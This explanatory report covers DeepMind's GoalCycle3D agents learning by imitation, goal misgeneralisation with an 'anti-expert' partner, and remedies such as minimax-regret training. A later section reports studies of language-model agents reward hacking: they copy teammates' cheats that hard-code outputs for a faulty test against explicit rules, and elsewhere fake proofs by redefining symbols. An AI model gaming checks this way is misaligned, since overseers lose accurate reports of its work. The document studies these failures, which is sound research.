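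Without this loss, agents scored zero even though an expert was there to follow. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that these agents treated the expert as background noise. Their later analysis of the networks supports this. They trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's memory whether the expert was currently visible. It did well on agents trained with the loss and poorly on those trained without it, although the loss required the network to represent only where the expert was, not whether it was present.

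This result qualifies the researchers' statement that an agent can learn cultural transmission purely from its own reward. The developers did not reward the agent for copying, but they decided in advance that the other figure in the world was worth tracking. How much of this help an agent needs is debatable. Leibo, Köster and colleagues (2022) argue in *What is the simplest model that can account for high-fidelity imitation?* that very little has to be built in, and that faithful imitation can emerge from general trial-and-error learning in the right environments. They also worked at DeepMind and cite the GoalCycle3D agents.

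The two positions are closer than they appear. Bhoopchand and colleagues think the loss might be unnecessary in a simpler world, where the expert stands out more, or with a more powerful learning algorithm. They also point out that human infants have a similar built-in bias towards the movements of living things. The loss trains the network to locate the expert, but the agent learns what to do with that information from reward. Still, ten failures out of ten are strong evidence that this agent needed some help to notice the expert in this world.

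#### Hiding the expert during the episode

Expert dropout in GoalCycle3D makes the expert come and go within an episode, whereas earlier practice removed the expert for whole episodes. The goal order stays the same throughout the episode, so what the agent saw the expert do is still useful after the expert disappears.

At each step, the expert bot switches between visible and hidden with a small probability p, so each stretch lasts 1/p steps on average. When p is 20/1,800, the bot appears or disappears about every 90 steps, which is too little time for it to complete a cycle in a large world. When p is 2/1,800, each stretch averages 900 steps, so the agent has to remember the order for much longer while the bot is hidden.

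Agents that always had the expert in view learned faster at first because they could rely on it throughout. But they ended up with lower CT scores than agents trained with dropout, both in training and in new tasks, because they could not continue once the expert had gone. The researchers present the version without dropout as a stand-in for the method of Ndousse and colleagues, but it is only approximate because it uses the attention loss instead of predicting the next view. Cook and colleagues later used a technique similar to dropout, gradually reducing the chance that an agent could see the previous generation of agents.

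Dropout determined whether the agent remembered what it had seen, whereas the agent needed the other ingredients to learn from the expert at all.

### From following to independence

To see how the ability develops, the researchers trained an agent with the first four ingredients in a small empty world with four spheres. (The world is 20 metres wide in the journal article and 16 in the preprint.) They kept the difficulty fixed and published one representative run, in which the agent went through four phases. These are easiest to see from the CT score and the agent's ordinary score together.

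In the first phase, the agent learned to move around and explored without earning much. In the second, it learned to earn points by following the expert, and its CT score rose to 0.75, the value for a perfect follower with no memory. In the third, it began to remember the cycle and continue it after the expert disappeared. Its CT score approached 1 and its ordinary score kept rising.

In the fourth phase, the CT score fell back towards zero while the ordinary score rose further, because the agent had learned to find the order by itself. It tried a sphere, used the result to rule out some possible orders, and followed the correct cycle once it had found it. It also became more efficient than the bot, which always walks through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge is enough.

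An agent trained without an expert never acquired this last ability and learned to avoid the spheres instead. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe cultural transmission as a bridge to this kind of experimentation. Following the expert gives the agent successful episodes, from which it can learn how to move between spheres and that the spheres give rewards in a repeating cycle. This knowledge makes experiments worthwhile. The agent's network also receives the reward from the previous step as an input, which shows at once whether a guess was right.

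A gradually rising penalty can help agents learn without an expert, as it did for the experts in Goal Cycle. But the DeepMind agent later outgrew the expert that had helped it.

The fourth phase is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to stay open to guidance. The environment hadn't changed, and the expert still knew the order from the start while the agent didn't. But the agent could now find the order in a few tries, so watching the expert earned it little extra reward. It may still have been watching, since the low CT score shows only that it gained little from the expert.

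### Widening the tasks

The researchers wanted to study an agent in the third phase and keep it there. They reasoned that the tasks had to be hard enough for learning from the expert to stay more rewarding than working alone. In the preprint, they call this maintaining an "information asymmetry" between the expert and the agent. They avoided the fourth phase for practical reasons and say it would be an interesting subject for later work.

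The training recipe uses automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI used in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The training system draws each task's settings from ranges that it widens or narrows according to how well the agent is doing. OpenAI judged this by the agent's score. In GoalCycle3D, the highest possible score falls as the world grows, so the recipe uses the CT score instead.

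The first experiment varied only the size of the world. All the worlds started at 16 metres wide, and the agent went through the first three phases as before. Once its CT score passed 0.8, the upper limit on size rose a metre at a time to 37 metres. The CT score rose to nearly 1 and stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the run, and the agent never entered the fourth phase.

The researchers did not separately test why larger worlds have this effect, so the reason is uncertain. But walking between spheres takes longer in a larger world, so an agent that experiments spends more of its 1,800 steps on wrong guesses and has less time left to use the answer. In new worlds, the agent also keeps facing movement problems that the expert has mastered and it has not. Both factors would make the expert more useful.

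#### Seven settings at once

For their best agent, the researchers let the system control seven settings: the size of the world, the density of each of the two kinds of obstacle, the height and spacing of the bumps, the speed of the bot, and how often the bot appeared and disappeared. The system drew new tasks every ten minutes. In some of them, it fixed one setting at the edge of its current range and measured the agent's CT score there. If the average was above 0.85, it moved the edge outwards. If it was below 0.75, it moved the edge inwards. (Bhoopchand and colleagues say at one point that the ranges began to expand above 0.75, but their formal rule uses 0.85.)

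These thresholds select for memory, because a perfect follower that remembers nothing scores 0.75 and so can never widen the range. If the expert scores 20 and the agent matches it when they are together but earns nothing alone, the agent needs more than 14 points in the half-and-half version to pass 0.85. Following earns it 10 points, so it must earn more than 4 after the expert has gone.

The ranges began to widen after about 100 hours. The agent's performance on new tasks then dipped, and the expansion paused until performance recovered at around 150 hours. Different settings widened at different times, as the agent learned to jump over obstacles or cross rough ground. After 200 hours, the upper limit on world size dropped sharply and stayed unstable for a long time. The researchers think this happened because the system adjusts each setting independently. The agent they chose for detailed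 study had trained in worlds up to 26 metres wide, though the system allowed 32.

To test whether the gradual widening mattered, the researchers trained two other kinds of agent and tested them in worlds with obstacles. One kind faced the hardest settings from the start and learned almost nothing. The other trained on a random mixture of easy and hard worlds from the full range and reached only half the CT score of the agents with the automatic curriculum. Variety therefore helped, but the agents also needed to start with tasks in which they could discover that following was useful.

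The curriculum keeps the expert useful only if the tasks get harder before the agent learns to solve them alone. A low CT score can mean that the agent is struggling or that it has become independent, and the rule makes the tasks easier in both cases. Easier tasks help a struggling agent, but they would make an independent one need the expert even less. In the researchers' runs, the CT score passed the upper threshold during the third phase, so the tasks grew harder before the agent could learn to do without the expert. The researchers do not report what would happen if training continued long after the ranges had stopped growing.

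An agent can keep using an expert for hundreds of hours of training if the developers keep giving it tasks where the expert has an advantage. This is encouraging, but it depends on a supply of such tasks and on experts who can still do them. The agent relies on the expert because of how its training world is designed, and the first experiment shows that this reliance can disappear quickly when the world stays the same.

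### What the method assumes

Bhoopchand and colleagues expect their recipe to work in other tasks that need a repeated sequence of choices, and give cooking and finding one's way as examples. They also list the conditions it relies on. The agent must be able to see the expert, and the developers must be able to hide the expert and generate a wide variety of tasks. They add several conditions that are easier to overlook:

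- The agent can find a first reward fairly easily.
- The task needs no fine control of movement.
- Episodes are short.
- No mistake is irreversible.
- The goals are all visible.
- The correct order stays the same throughout an episode.

The goals are visible spheres that look different from everything else, so the agent only needs to learn their order from a demonstration. A new kitchen worker often has to learn which things matter as well as when to use them. The order is also fixed within an episode, so a remembered demonstration never goes out of date, and the agent had no reason to learn when to stop relying on its memory.

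The researchers write that the trained agent relies only on its LIDAR, but its network also receives the reward from the previous step. A simulator provides this reward automatically, whereas a robot in a real kitchen would need a way to determine, after each action, whether it had done the right thing. The researchers did not test how well the trained agent would copy without the reward signal.

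The preprint also lists the method's need for high-quality demonstrators during training as a limitation. The run with all seven settings lasted more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour, or more than 650,000 episodes. No person could demonstrate that often, so the method needs a demonstrator that costs almost nothing to run. In GoalCycle3D, the researchers could program a bot to demonstrate because they knew the solution to every generated task. They acknowledge that this is not usually possible in more difficult domains, and suggest that trained agents could serve as experts for the next generation of agents. The bot always visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent had no chance to learn that an expert might be wrong.

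## What these agents learn from human demonstrators

The GoalCycle3D agent trained only with expert bots. To test whether it could also learn from people, Bhoopchand and colleagues used recordings of a human player, because live testing was not feasible on the scale they needed. A team member who knew the correct order played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recording in the agent's world as the demonstrator. They switched off collisions for the recorded player so the agent could not knock it off course. None of the test tasks had appeared in training.

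### One person on a recording

The human player moved differently from a bot, taking a few seconds to get oriented and varying their path from lap to lap. The test was otherwise easy for the agent, because the player controlled the same kind of body as the bot, knew the answer and played almost perfectly.

The recording also could not react to the agent, so the recorded player carried on even if the agent fell behind, whereas a live demonstrator could wait. The researchers acknowledge that results from one player on their own team cannot support statistical claims about people in general. The test therefore does not show whether the agent could learn from a variety of people who can see it and respond to it.

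*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that its agent finished training with a CT score of 0.85 on four-sphere tasks in empty worlds. A perfect follower with no memory would score 0.75. If the agent exactly matched the player while the recording ran and earned nothing in the solo version, a score of 0.85 means it kept earning at 40% of the player's rate after the player disappeared. If it followed less closely, it must have remembered more to reach the same score.

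The figure comes from a single training run, and the agent scored lower on tasks with five spheres. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the worlds were to the agent. The preprint describes them as 32 metres wide, larger than any it had trained in, but the journal article gives the width of the empty ones as 20 metres.

The person may have been harder to learn from than the bot. In the experiment that varied only world size, the CT score with human recordings stayed below the training score, even once the training worlds were larger than the test worlds. The researchers suggest the switch from bot to person as one likely reason, though the test tasks differed from training in other ways.

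### After the demonstrator leaves

To test how long the agent could remember a demonstration, the researchers ran episodes of 9,000 steps, five times as long as those in training, and scored them in ten trials of 900 steps. The demonstrator was present only for the first trial, and the agent then had to continue alone in the same world with the same order. The researchers ran this test on the four-sphere tasks, using both bots and human recordings as demonstrators.

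The agent kept scoring well for several trials after the demonstrator had gone, while one trained without expert dropout failed at once. The later trials may not measure memory of the demonstration alone, though. Each time the agent completes a lap, it passes the spheres in the right order again and its network receives a reward at each one, which may refresh its memory. Still, the agent must have first learned the order from the demonstration, because it could not solve the task when the researchers left the demonstrator out.

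### Two ways round the cycle

The two-option test checks whether an observer copies the solution it was shown. Dawson and Foss introduced it in a 1965 study of budgerigars. In GoalCycle3D, the two options are the two directions round the cycle. The researchers ran pairs of episodes in which the bot went round in opposite directions. An agent that had worked out the order for itself should match the bot's direction about half the time. Across 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the bot's direction.

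This is very strong evidence that the demonstration determined what the agent did. The measure excludes episodes in which the agent never completed a correct cycle, so it shows how faithfully the agent copied when it succeeded, but not how often it succeeded. The demonstrators were bots, so there is no equivalent figure for the human player. A drawback of the agent's fidelity is that it also repeated a wrong order after a bot had shown it one.

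### Harder worlds and unsteady experts

The researchers also used bots to test how far the agent's ability generalised. The bot left halfway through each episode, and the researchers divided the agent's score for the whole episode by the bot's score for the first half. An agent that followed perfectly but remembered nothing would get a ratio of 1, and one that also remembered perfectly would get 2.

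With five spheres in a flat, empty world, the agent remembered the correct path perfectly, however many times it crossed itself. The agent also remembered well with four spheres, which it had not trained on. With six, it remembered well if the path did not cross itself. If a six-sphere path had many crossings, the agent could still follow the bot but had trouble remembering the order.

Scores fell gradually as the worlds grew. When both the terrain and the obstacles were harder than anything in training, the agent still followed the demonstrator almost perfectly but could not remember the order. The researchers suggest that larger worlds need more memory because each lap of the demonstration takes longer.

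The researchers also made the bot's movements partly random, which never happened in training. The agent could work out and remember the best path until the noise exceeded 30%, and could still follow the bot at 50%. Above 50%, the bot's behaviour was no use as a guide. As in the harder worlds, the agent lost the ability to remember the path before it lost the ability to follow the bot.

Agents that learn from people must tolerate some noise, because people do not move like path-finding software. But random deviations from the right path are probably easier to handle than what people actually do, such as stopping to talk or walking confidently to the wrong place.

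### A neuron that tracks the expert

The classifier that detected the expert's presence from the agent's memory also showed which units of the memory held this information. The researchers trained it on 200 episodes in which the expert left at random times. It learned a weight for each unit and put more than 90% of the total weight on a small number of them. The researchers call these units social neurons, and their activity changes sharply when the expert disappears.

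To check this, the researchers replaced the social neurons' values with random ones, and then did the same to all the other units instead. The classifier needed only the social neurons to predict reliably whether the expert was present. In agents trained without the attention loss, no unit stood out in this way.

These changes affected only the classifier's input. They show where the memory holds the information, but not whether the agent uses it to decide between following the expert and relying on its memory. Researchers could test that by fixing a social neuron's value during an episode and checking whether the agent behaves as if the expert were still there.

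Another unit, the goal neuron, becomes active when the agent enters a sphere, even if the sphere brings no reward. In the episodes the researchers examined, it responded less strongly to wrong spheres than to correct ones when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was present. This might mean that the expert's presence outweighs the agent's own evidence of a mistake, but a few episodes are not enough to tell.

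### A route, an order or an intention

None of these tests shows whether the agent remembers a route through the world or the order of the spheres, such as blue after red. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the spheres stay where they are. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves, while keeping their order the same. An agent that had stored a route would then go to the wrong places. An office robot with the same weakness would fail if somebody moved a bin.

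It is also unclear whether the agent copies anything like an intention. A person who sees a colleague drop a banana skin beside the bin understands that it was supposed to go in. In GoalCycle3D, a competent expert enters the spheres it is trying to reach, so copying its choices and inferring its aims lead to the same behaviour. The noise test comes closest to separating the two, since the agent recalled a good path rather than the bot's random movements. But it could have done so by remembering only which spheres brought a reward. The researchers leave open whether this kind of training could produce agents that infer beliefs, desires and intentions.

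### Demonstrations through the agent's own eyes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, a much larger DeepMind agent that several of the same researchers worked on. AdA also learned by reinforcement learning, in a simulated 3D world where hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. For example, two objects of the same colour may turn into the one AdA needs, while another pair may disappear and make the task impossible. AdA gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory between them, so it can experiment first and use the results later.

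A teacher gave AdA a demonstration by controlling its body for the first try, while AdA's network received its usual observations. AdA then took over for the second try. This was easier than the GoalCycle3D test because AdA didn't have to watch another body and translate someone else's movements into its own. However, AdA had never trained with demonstrations of this kind.

In the main test, the teacher was a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks. Across 30 tasks, AdA's median score was higher with a demonstration than without one, however many tries it had, but AdA's median never matched the teacher's. AdA usually learned from the demonstration when the solution used one or two rules. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and did about as well as without a demonstration. The demonstration lowered its score on only one task.

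The researchers tried human demonstrations on six of these tasks, including some where the trained teacher's demonstrations had helped and some where they had not. They single out two successes and three failures. In both successes, AdA came close to the best possible score and did better than the human demonstrator. One of the two required reaching a yellow cube on the right. Without help, AdA tended to go to a black cube instead, but after the human demonstration it went to the yellow one on its next try.

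Two of the failures were on tasks the trained teacher could not do either. In one, AdA had to use a third object to push two others together, because touching them would destroy them, and very few of its training tasks required anything similar. The human demonstrations seem to have helped AdA choose among things it could already do. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations gave it no new abilities.

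### Robots that copy people

By 2026, some robots could copy a person after a single demonstration, but they had learned to do so differently from the agents in this report. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to two earlier lines of work. One trained systems to infer a task from a demonstration, and the other used reinforcement learning to train agents that adapt to the results of their own actions. The main robots that companies and universities tested with human demonstrations in 2026 learned from recorded behaviour, as in the first line of work.

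Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, published in August 2026, describes a robot system that takes its instructions from a video of a person. On tasks outside its training data, it completed 66% of the steps after one video, while a comparable system with written instructions completed 9%. These are success rates for individual steps, since people intervened after each failure so that the robot could attempt the rest of the task. In one test, the robot began potting a plant five minutes after staff recorded a person doing it.

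In another video, the person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but the robot did the same step carefully. Skild AI concludes that the system treats a demonstration as a goal rather than a set of movements to copy. The robot may also have learned to do the step carefully from careful demonstrations in its training data. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on adding visual reasoning to this kind of imitation, argues that existing methods rely too much on matching actions and have trouble when the same actions could serve different purposes.

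Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstrators usually held a pair of grippers that recorded their movements in a form the robot could use directly. In some cases, the robot copied a person who had used their bare hands in front of its cameras. These bare-handed demonstrations are the closest of the tests to watching a colleague in an office, but Generalist AI gives no success rate for them.

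*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) also shows a robot imitating a person after one demonstration. But NVIDIA explains that the system stores its recent experience in a set of weights that it keeps updating as it works, so it is not strictly learning with fixed weights.

Robots do not always use a demonstration well. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) used behaviour cloning to train systems that receive one demonstration as an extra input. After training on 2,000 simulated drawing tasks, their system copied a person's new drawings with 80.7% less error than one that had seen only the finished picture. But when they trained a robot on only three ways of folding laundry, it succeeded in 59 of 75 attempts with a demonstration, while a robot given written instructions succeeded in 74 of 75. The robot given a demonstration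 sometimes did a different fold from the one it had been shown. The variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each, which fits the GoalCycle3D finding that agents needed varied worlds to learn to use an expert.

These robots show how much a single human demonstration can convey. They provide little evidence about whether an agent that learns from reward will pay attention to people, because they were trained to reproduce recorded behaviour, using data that came largely from people.

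### Live teachers

No embodied agent trained by reinforcement learning seems to have learned in context from live people in any test published in 2025 or 2026. In an earlier experiment that came close, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained an agent in simple grid worlds to work out which of two kinds of object its partner wanted and to help collect it. The agent did well with human partners, but it only had to infer which of two options they wanted, whereas the GoalCycle3D agent had to remember a whole sequence.

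*InterPReT* (2026) involved a variety of live teachers, but its driving agent learned by retraining rather than in context. The results cover 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. They could give as many demonstrations as they liked, test what the agent had learned and then teach it more, which is impossible with a recording.

The researchers excluded one more participant as an outlier. The agent this person taught drove more slowly on average than one that only steered left.

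## What happens when the demonstrator is wrong

The GoalCycle3D agent trained only with experts that knew the correct order of the spheres. Edward Hughes, one of the researchers who trained it, told other DeepMind researchers how it behaved with a bot that had the order wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues measured this behaviour and used it as their main example of an agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

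### The anti-expert

The researchers tested the trained agent in worlds 32 metres wide, with obstacles and five spheres. They paired it with one of three partners: the usual expert bot, a bot that acted at random, or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 random seeds with each partner. The partner stayed in view for the whole episode, whereas in training the bot had appeared and disappeared.

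When paired with the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert, according to the website for *Goal Misgeneralization*. When paired with the anti-expert, it followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next and scored far lower than a random policy. Standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 point. The agent's skill at getting around obstacles made its score worse because it reached more of the wrong spheres. The researchers published the average scores as a chart, and their text does not discuss the pairing with the random bot.

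The agent kept losing points even though its network received the previous step's reward as an input. It could have learned a lot from the penalties. Suppose, for example, that the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the anti-expert goes 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. A follower earns a point at sphere 1 and loses one at every sphere after that. It cannot recognise the mistake from the anti-expert's movements, because this route is one of the twelve possible cycles and would be correct in some other episode. But the penalty at sphere 3 rules out the six cycles in which 1 and 3 are neighbours. The penalty at sphere 5 leaves two possible cycles, and the penalty at sphere 2 leaves only the correct one, so an agent that reasoned perfectly would know the whole order after three mistakes.

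Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the penalty and then explore. Agents can learn to benefit from a demonstrator they should not copy, as the learner did in one of Borsa and colleagues' fruit tasks. But that learner had trained with a teacher whose rewards were the reverse of its own, whereas the GoalCycle3D agent had never encountered such a partner.

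### A wrong goal from a correct reward

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward its developers wrote. The reward in GoalCycle3D contained no such mistake, since it depended only on whether the agent itself visited the right spheres.

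Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a simple breakdown because the agent remains capable. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. When they paired it with the anti-expert, it still moved skilfully and kept up with its partner.

This happens because training left the goal underspecified. The expert was always right during training, so "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "do what the expert does" called for the same actions and earned the same reward. Which goal an agent learns then depends on the tendencies of its network and on chance. *colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* describes an experiment with more than 1,000 simple agents that learned to find an object. Retraining them with only a different random seed could change which features they preferred.

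*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a post for general readers, describes the goal the agent learned as "follow the red agent". The research paper's description, "imitate the demonstration", fits better because the agent also repeated a wrong route after the bot had left and there was nobody to follow.

Bhoopchand and colleagues, the original team, had themselves seen the agent copy wrong routes. They call this objective misgeneralisation and find it unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also describes a more troubling case, in which a bot went round the spheres correctly for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong order. The agent followed the bot, even though the agent had already earned points on the correct route and, in other tests, could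 remember such a route once the bot had gone. The researchers illustrate each of these behaviours with a single episode, so the 100 seeds with the anti-expert are stronger evidence.

How well the example fits the definition is debatable. Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, or become capable with a little extra training, but they do not report any such training. This agent could not solve the task without a demonstrator, because its curriculum had kept it from learning to find the order by experiment. It may have followed the anti-expert partly because it had no better method. Still, it could have avoided most of the penalties without knowing the order, by staying away from the spheres.

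Nobody set out to produce this failure. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* notes that it needed "no coaxing at all", unlike several other examples in the paper. Shah and colleagues caution that examples built on purpose give little information about how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Deference or a lack of loyalty

Following a demonstrator can be the right behaviour even when it lowers the agent's reward. The reward may leave out something people care about, such as the half-read newspapers in the office. Someone who wants the robot to leave the newspapers alone then needs it to defer to a person even when doing so lowers its reward. If an agent stops following its guide whenever that would increase its reward, people can correct it only to the extent that the reward is accurate. On this view, human oversight needs the kind of deference the agent shows to the anti-expert.

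The experiment gives this view little support. The agent did follow its partner while losing points, but nothing suggests that it had learned to put a guide's judgement above its reward. In training, following the guide had always earned points, so the agent learned to follow. It kept following in the test because its weights no longer changed. If the researchers had resumed training with the anti-expert, the penalties would have made following less likely. This kind of deference lasts only until the agent trains on cases where deferring lowers its reward, and those are the cases where an overseer would need it to defer.

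The anti-expert only walked to the wrong places. It also never tried to correct the agent, so the experiment did not measure whether the agent would stop, change course or accept an instruction when somebody wanted it to.

The results fit better with a less comfortable view, that the agent follows whoever is present and anyone could lead it anywhere. The agent followed the expert bot, the anti-expert and the recordings of a human player, and its training gave it no reason to treat them differently. The attention loss trained its network to keep track of the nearest other player, whoever that was. An office robot with the same habit would learn from both experienced colleagues and mischievous visitors.

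Even so, the agent had only one partner at a time, so it never had to choose between two demonstrators who disagreed, or between a person and a bot. The researchers showed that it did not reject a bad guide, which is a weaker finding than showing that it would leave a good guide for a bad one. A better test of loyalty would give the agent two partners on different routes, one of whom had been reliable earlier in the episode.

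Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect that this would teach the agent to be selective about whom it copies. They did not test this on the GoalCycle3D agent.

Their remedy would probably help with the anti-expert, but it would weaken oversight because the agent would learn to judge demonstrators by its own reward. If a colleague left the newspapers alone for a reason the reward omits, the agent would see a poor demonstrator. For the agent to defer to particular people, its developers would have to give it a way to recognise them and a reason to follow them that does not depend on the rest of its reward.

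### Cheating that spreads between language models

Language-model agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another, although they were not trained in an environment with an expert to follow. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, each a single session of a model. Reward hacking here means passing an automatic check by cheating on the task.

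Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. Under the instructions, the agent could not tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and had to report a task it could not complete. It could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the output that the faulty test required.

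When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' code from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents in these teams came up with the cheats themselves, so problems that tempted every agent could explain some of the difference. But when Vaid planted a cheat in the file and varied only what surrounded it, agents copied it about as often.

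The 94% figure applies to one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used for the first 14 experiments. A later experiment compared three OpenAI models according to how many accepted cheats they saw:

| Accepted cheats in view | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the setting.

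#### Rejection and warnings

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection, but the results suggest that it offers some, though much less than one would want. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats, 59 (34%) still cheated, which is far below 94% but far above the 7% of agents that cheated alone.

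Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. One is that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission. One sentence saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, with no example to copy. Of the team agents given an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The other explanation is that a teammate's cheat shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which correct code always failed. This would explain why a cheat spread even when it was rejected. The experiments support both explanations, which are compatible.

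Agents copied cheats written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A cheat's apparent author mattered less. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. A chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. A warning from an honest agent helped a great deal if it came before the cheat had been accepted, with 20% of agents cheating afterwards. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

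The cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. But on the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

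#### How this compares with the anti-expert

In both cases, agents copied another actor despite having information that should have stopped them. The GoalCycle3D agent received penalties, and the language models had a written rule. Their weights were fixed while they copied, and the copying could continue after the demonstration ended.

But the GoalCycle3D agent lost points by following the anti-expert, whereas a language model that copied a cheat passed the test and could expect the system to accept its work. The language model's behaviour shows that it would break a rule to achieve visible success, which is different from following a partner even when that leads to failure.

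The copying also had different origins. The GoalCycle3D agent learned to copy because its training world rewarded the results. Vaid used ordinary released models and did not train them to copy teammates for the study. Vaid suggests they may have acquired the tendency from human text or from training to please human evaluators, but the experiments do not test this. The experiments do show that an agent may still follow bad examples even if its training world contained no expert.

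Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments don't show how often one would arise in real use. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that nobody planted. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could make an unproved statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

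### Training worlds that expose the wrong goal

The most direct remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to train in situations where the intended and unintended goals require different actions. Shah and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from left to right past obstacles to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the far right during training, the agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. It earned almost the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible. When they placed the coin at random within the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was.

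A modest amount of variety was enough there, but the developers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety. They also suggest training several models that all fit the data and asking a person when the models disagree, though an agent that acted only when all the models agreed might ask too often.

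*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a way to automatically find situations that reveal which goal an agent has learned. Its simplest example is a mouse that must find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so the mouse can do well by learning to go there. Only a maze with the cheese elsewhere shows whether the mouse learned to find the cheese or to go to the corner.

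Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in a share α of the training mazes, and the score in each maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes and does as well as possible in the rest, so its average score is within α of the best possible. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average is only within some ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the mouse that ignores the cheese. The corresponding situations in GoalCycle3D are those with an unreliable expert, and training included none of them (α = 0).

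The proposed alternative trains on regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a maze θ and the score of the current policy π:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

An adversary chooses mazes to make the regret as large as possible, and training tries to make this worst case as small as possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose mazes where that matters. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy has no regret in any of them. The smallest possible worst case is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it falls short by at most ε on average, whatever mazes it meets later. (For an agent that cannot see everything, as in GoalCycle3D, the guarantee is weaker, because even the best policy has some regret.)

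This guarantee assumes an ideal adversary and nearly ideal training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested practical versions in three grid worlds against ordinary training on randomly sampled levels. In two of the worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the third, about 1% was enough. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method produced the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing, and some needed fewer. The strongest method succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

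That method received the exact best score for each level from a program that could solve the level. Without this information, the software had to estimate the best score from the highest score the agent had achieved. In the most complex world, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, the estimates were so poor that one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The methods could also fail when revealing levels were extremely rare or absent, because the adversary had few or none to select. They could overcome this only if the software could create such levels by editing existing ones.

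None of the three worlds contained a demonstrator, so they provide only indirect evidence about the anti-expert. The method looks feasible in GoalCycle3D, where the developers know the correct order and can estimate how well an agent could do. But the task generator would have to be able to produce bad experts, so somebody must first think of varying the experts' reliability.

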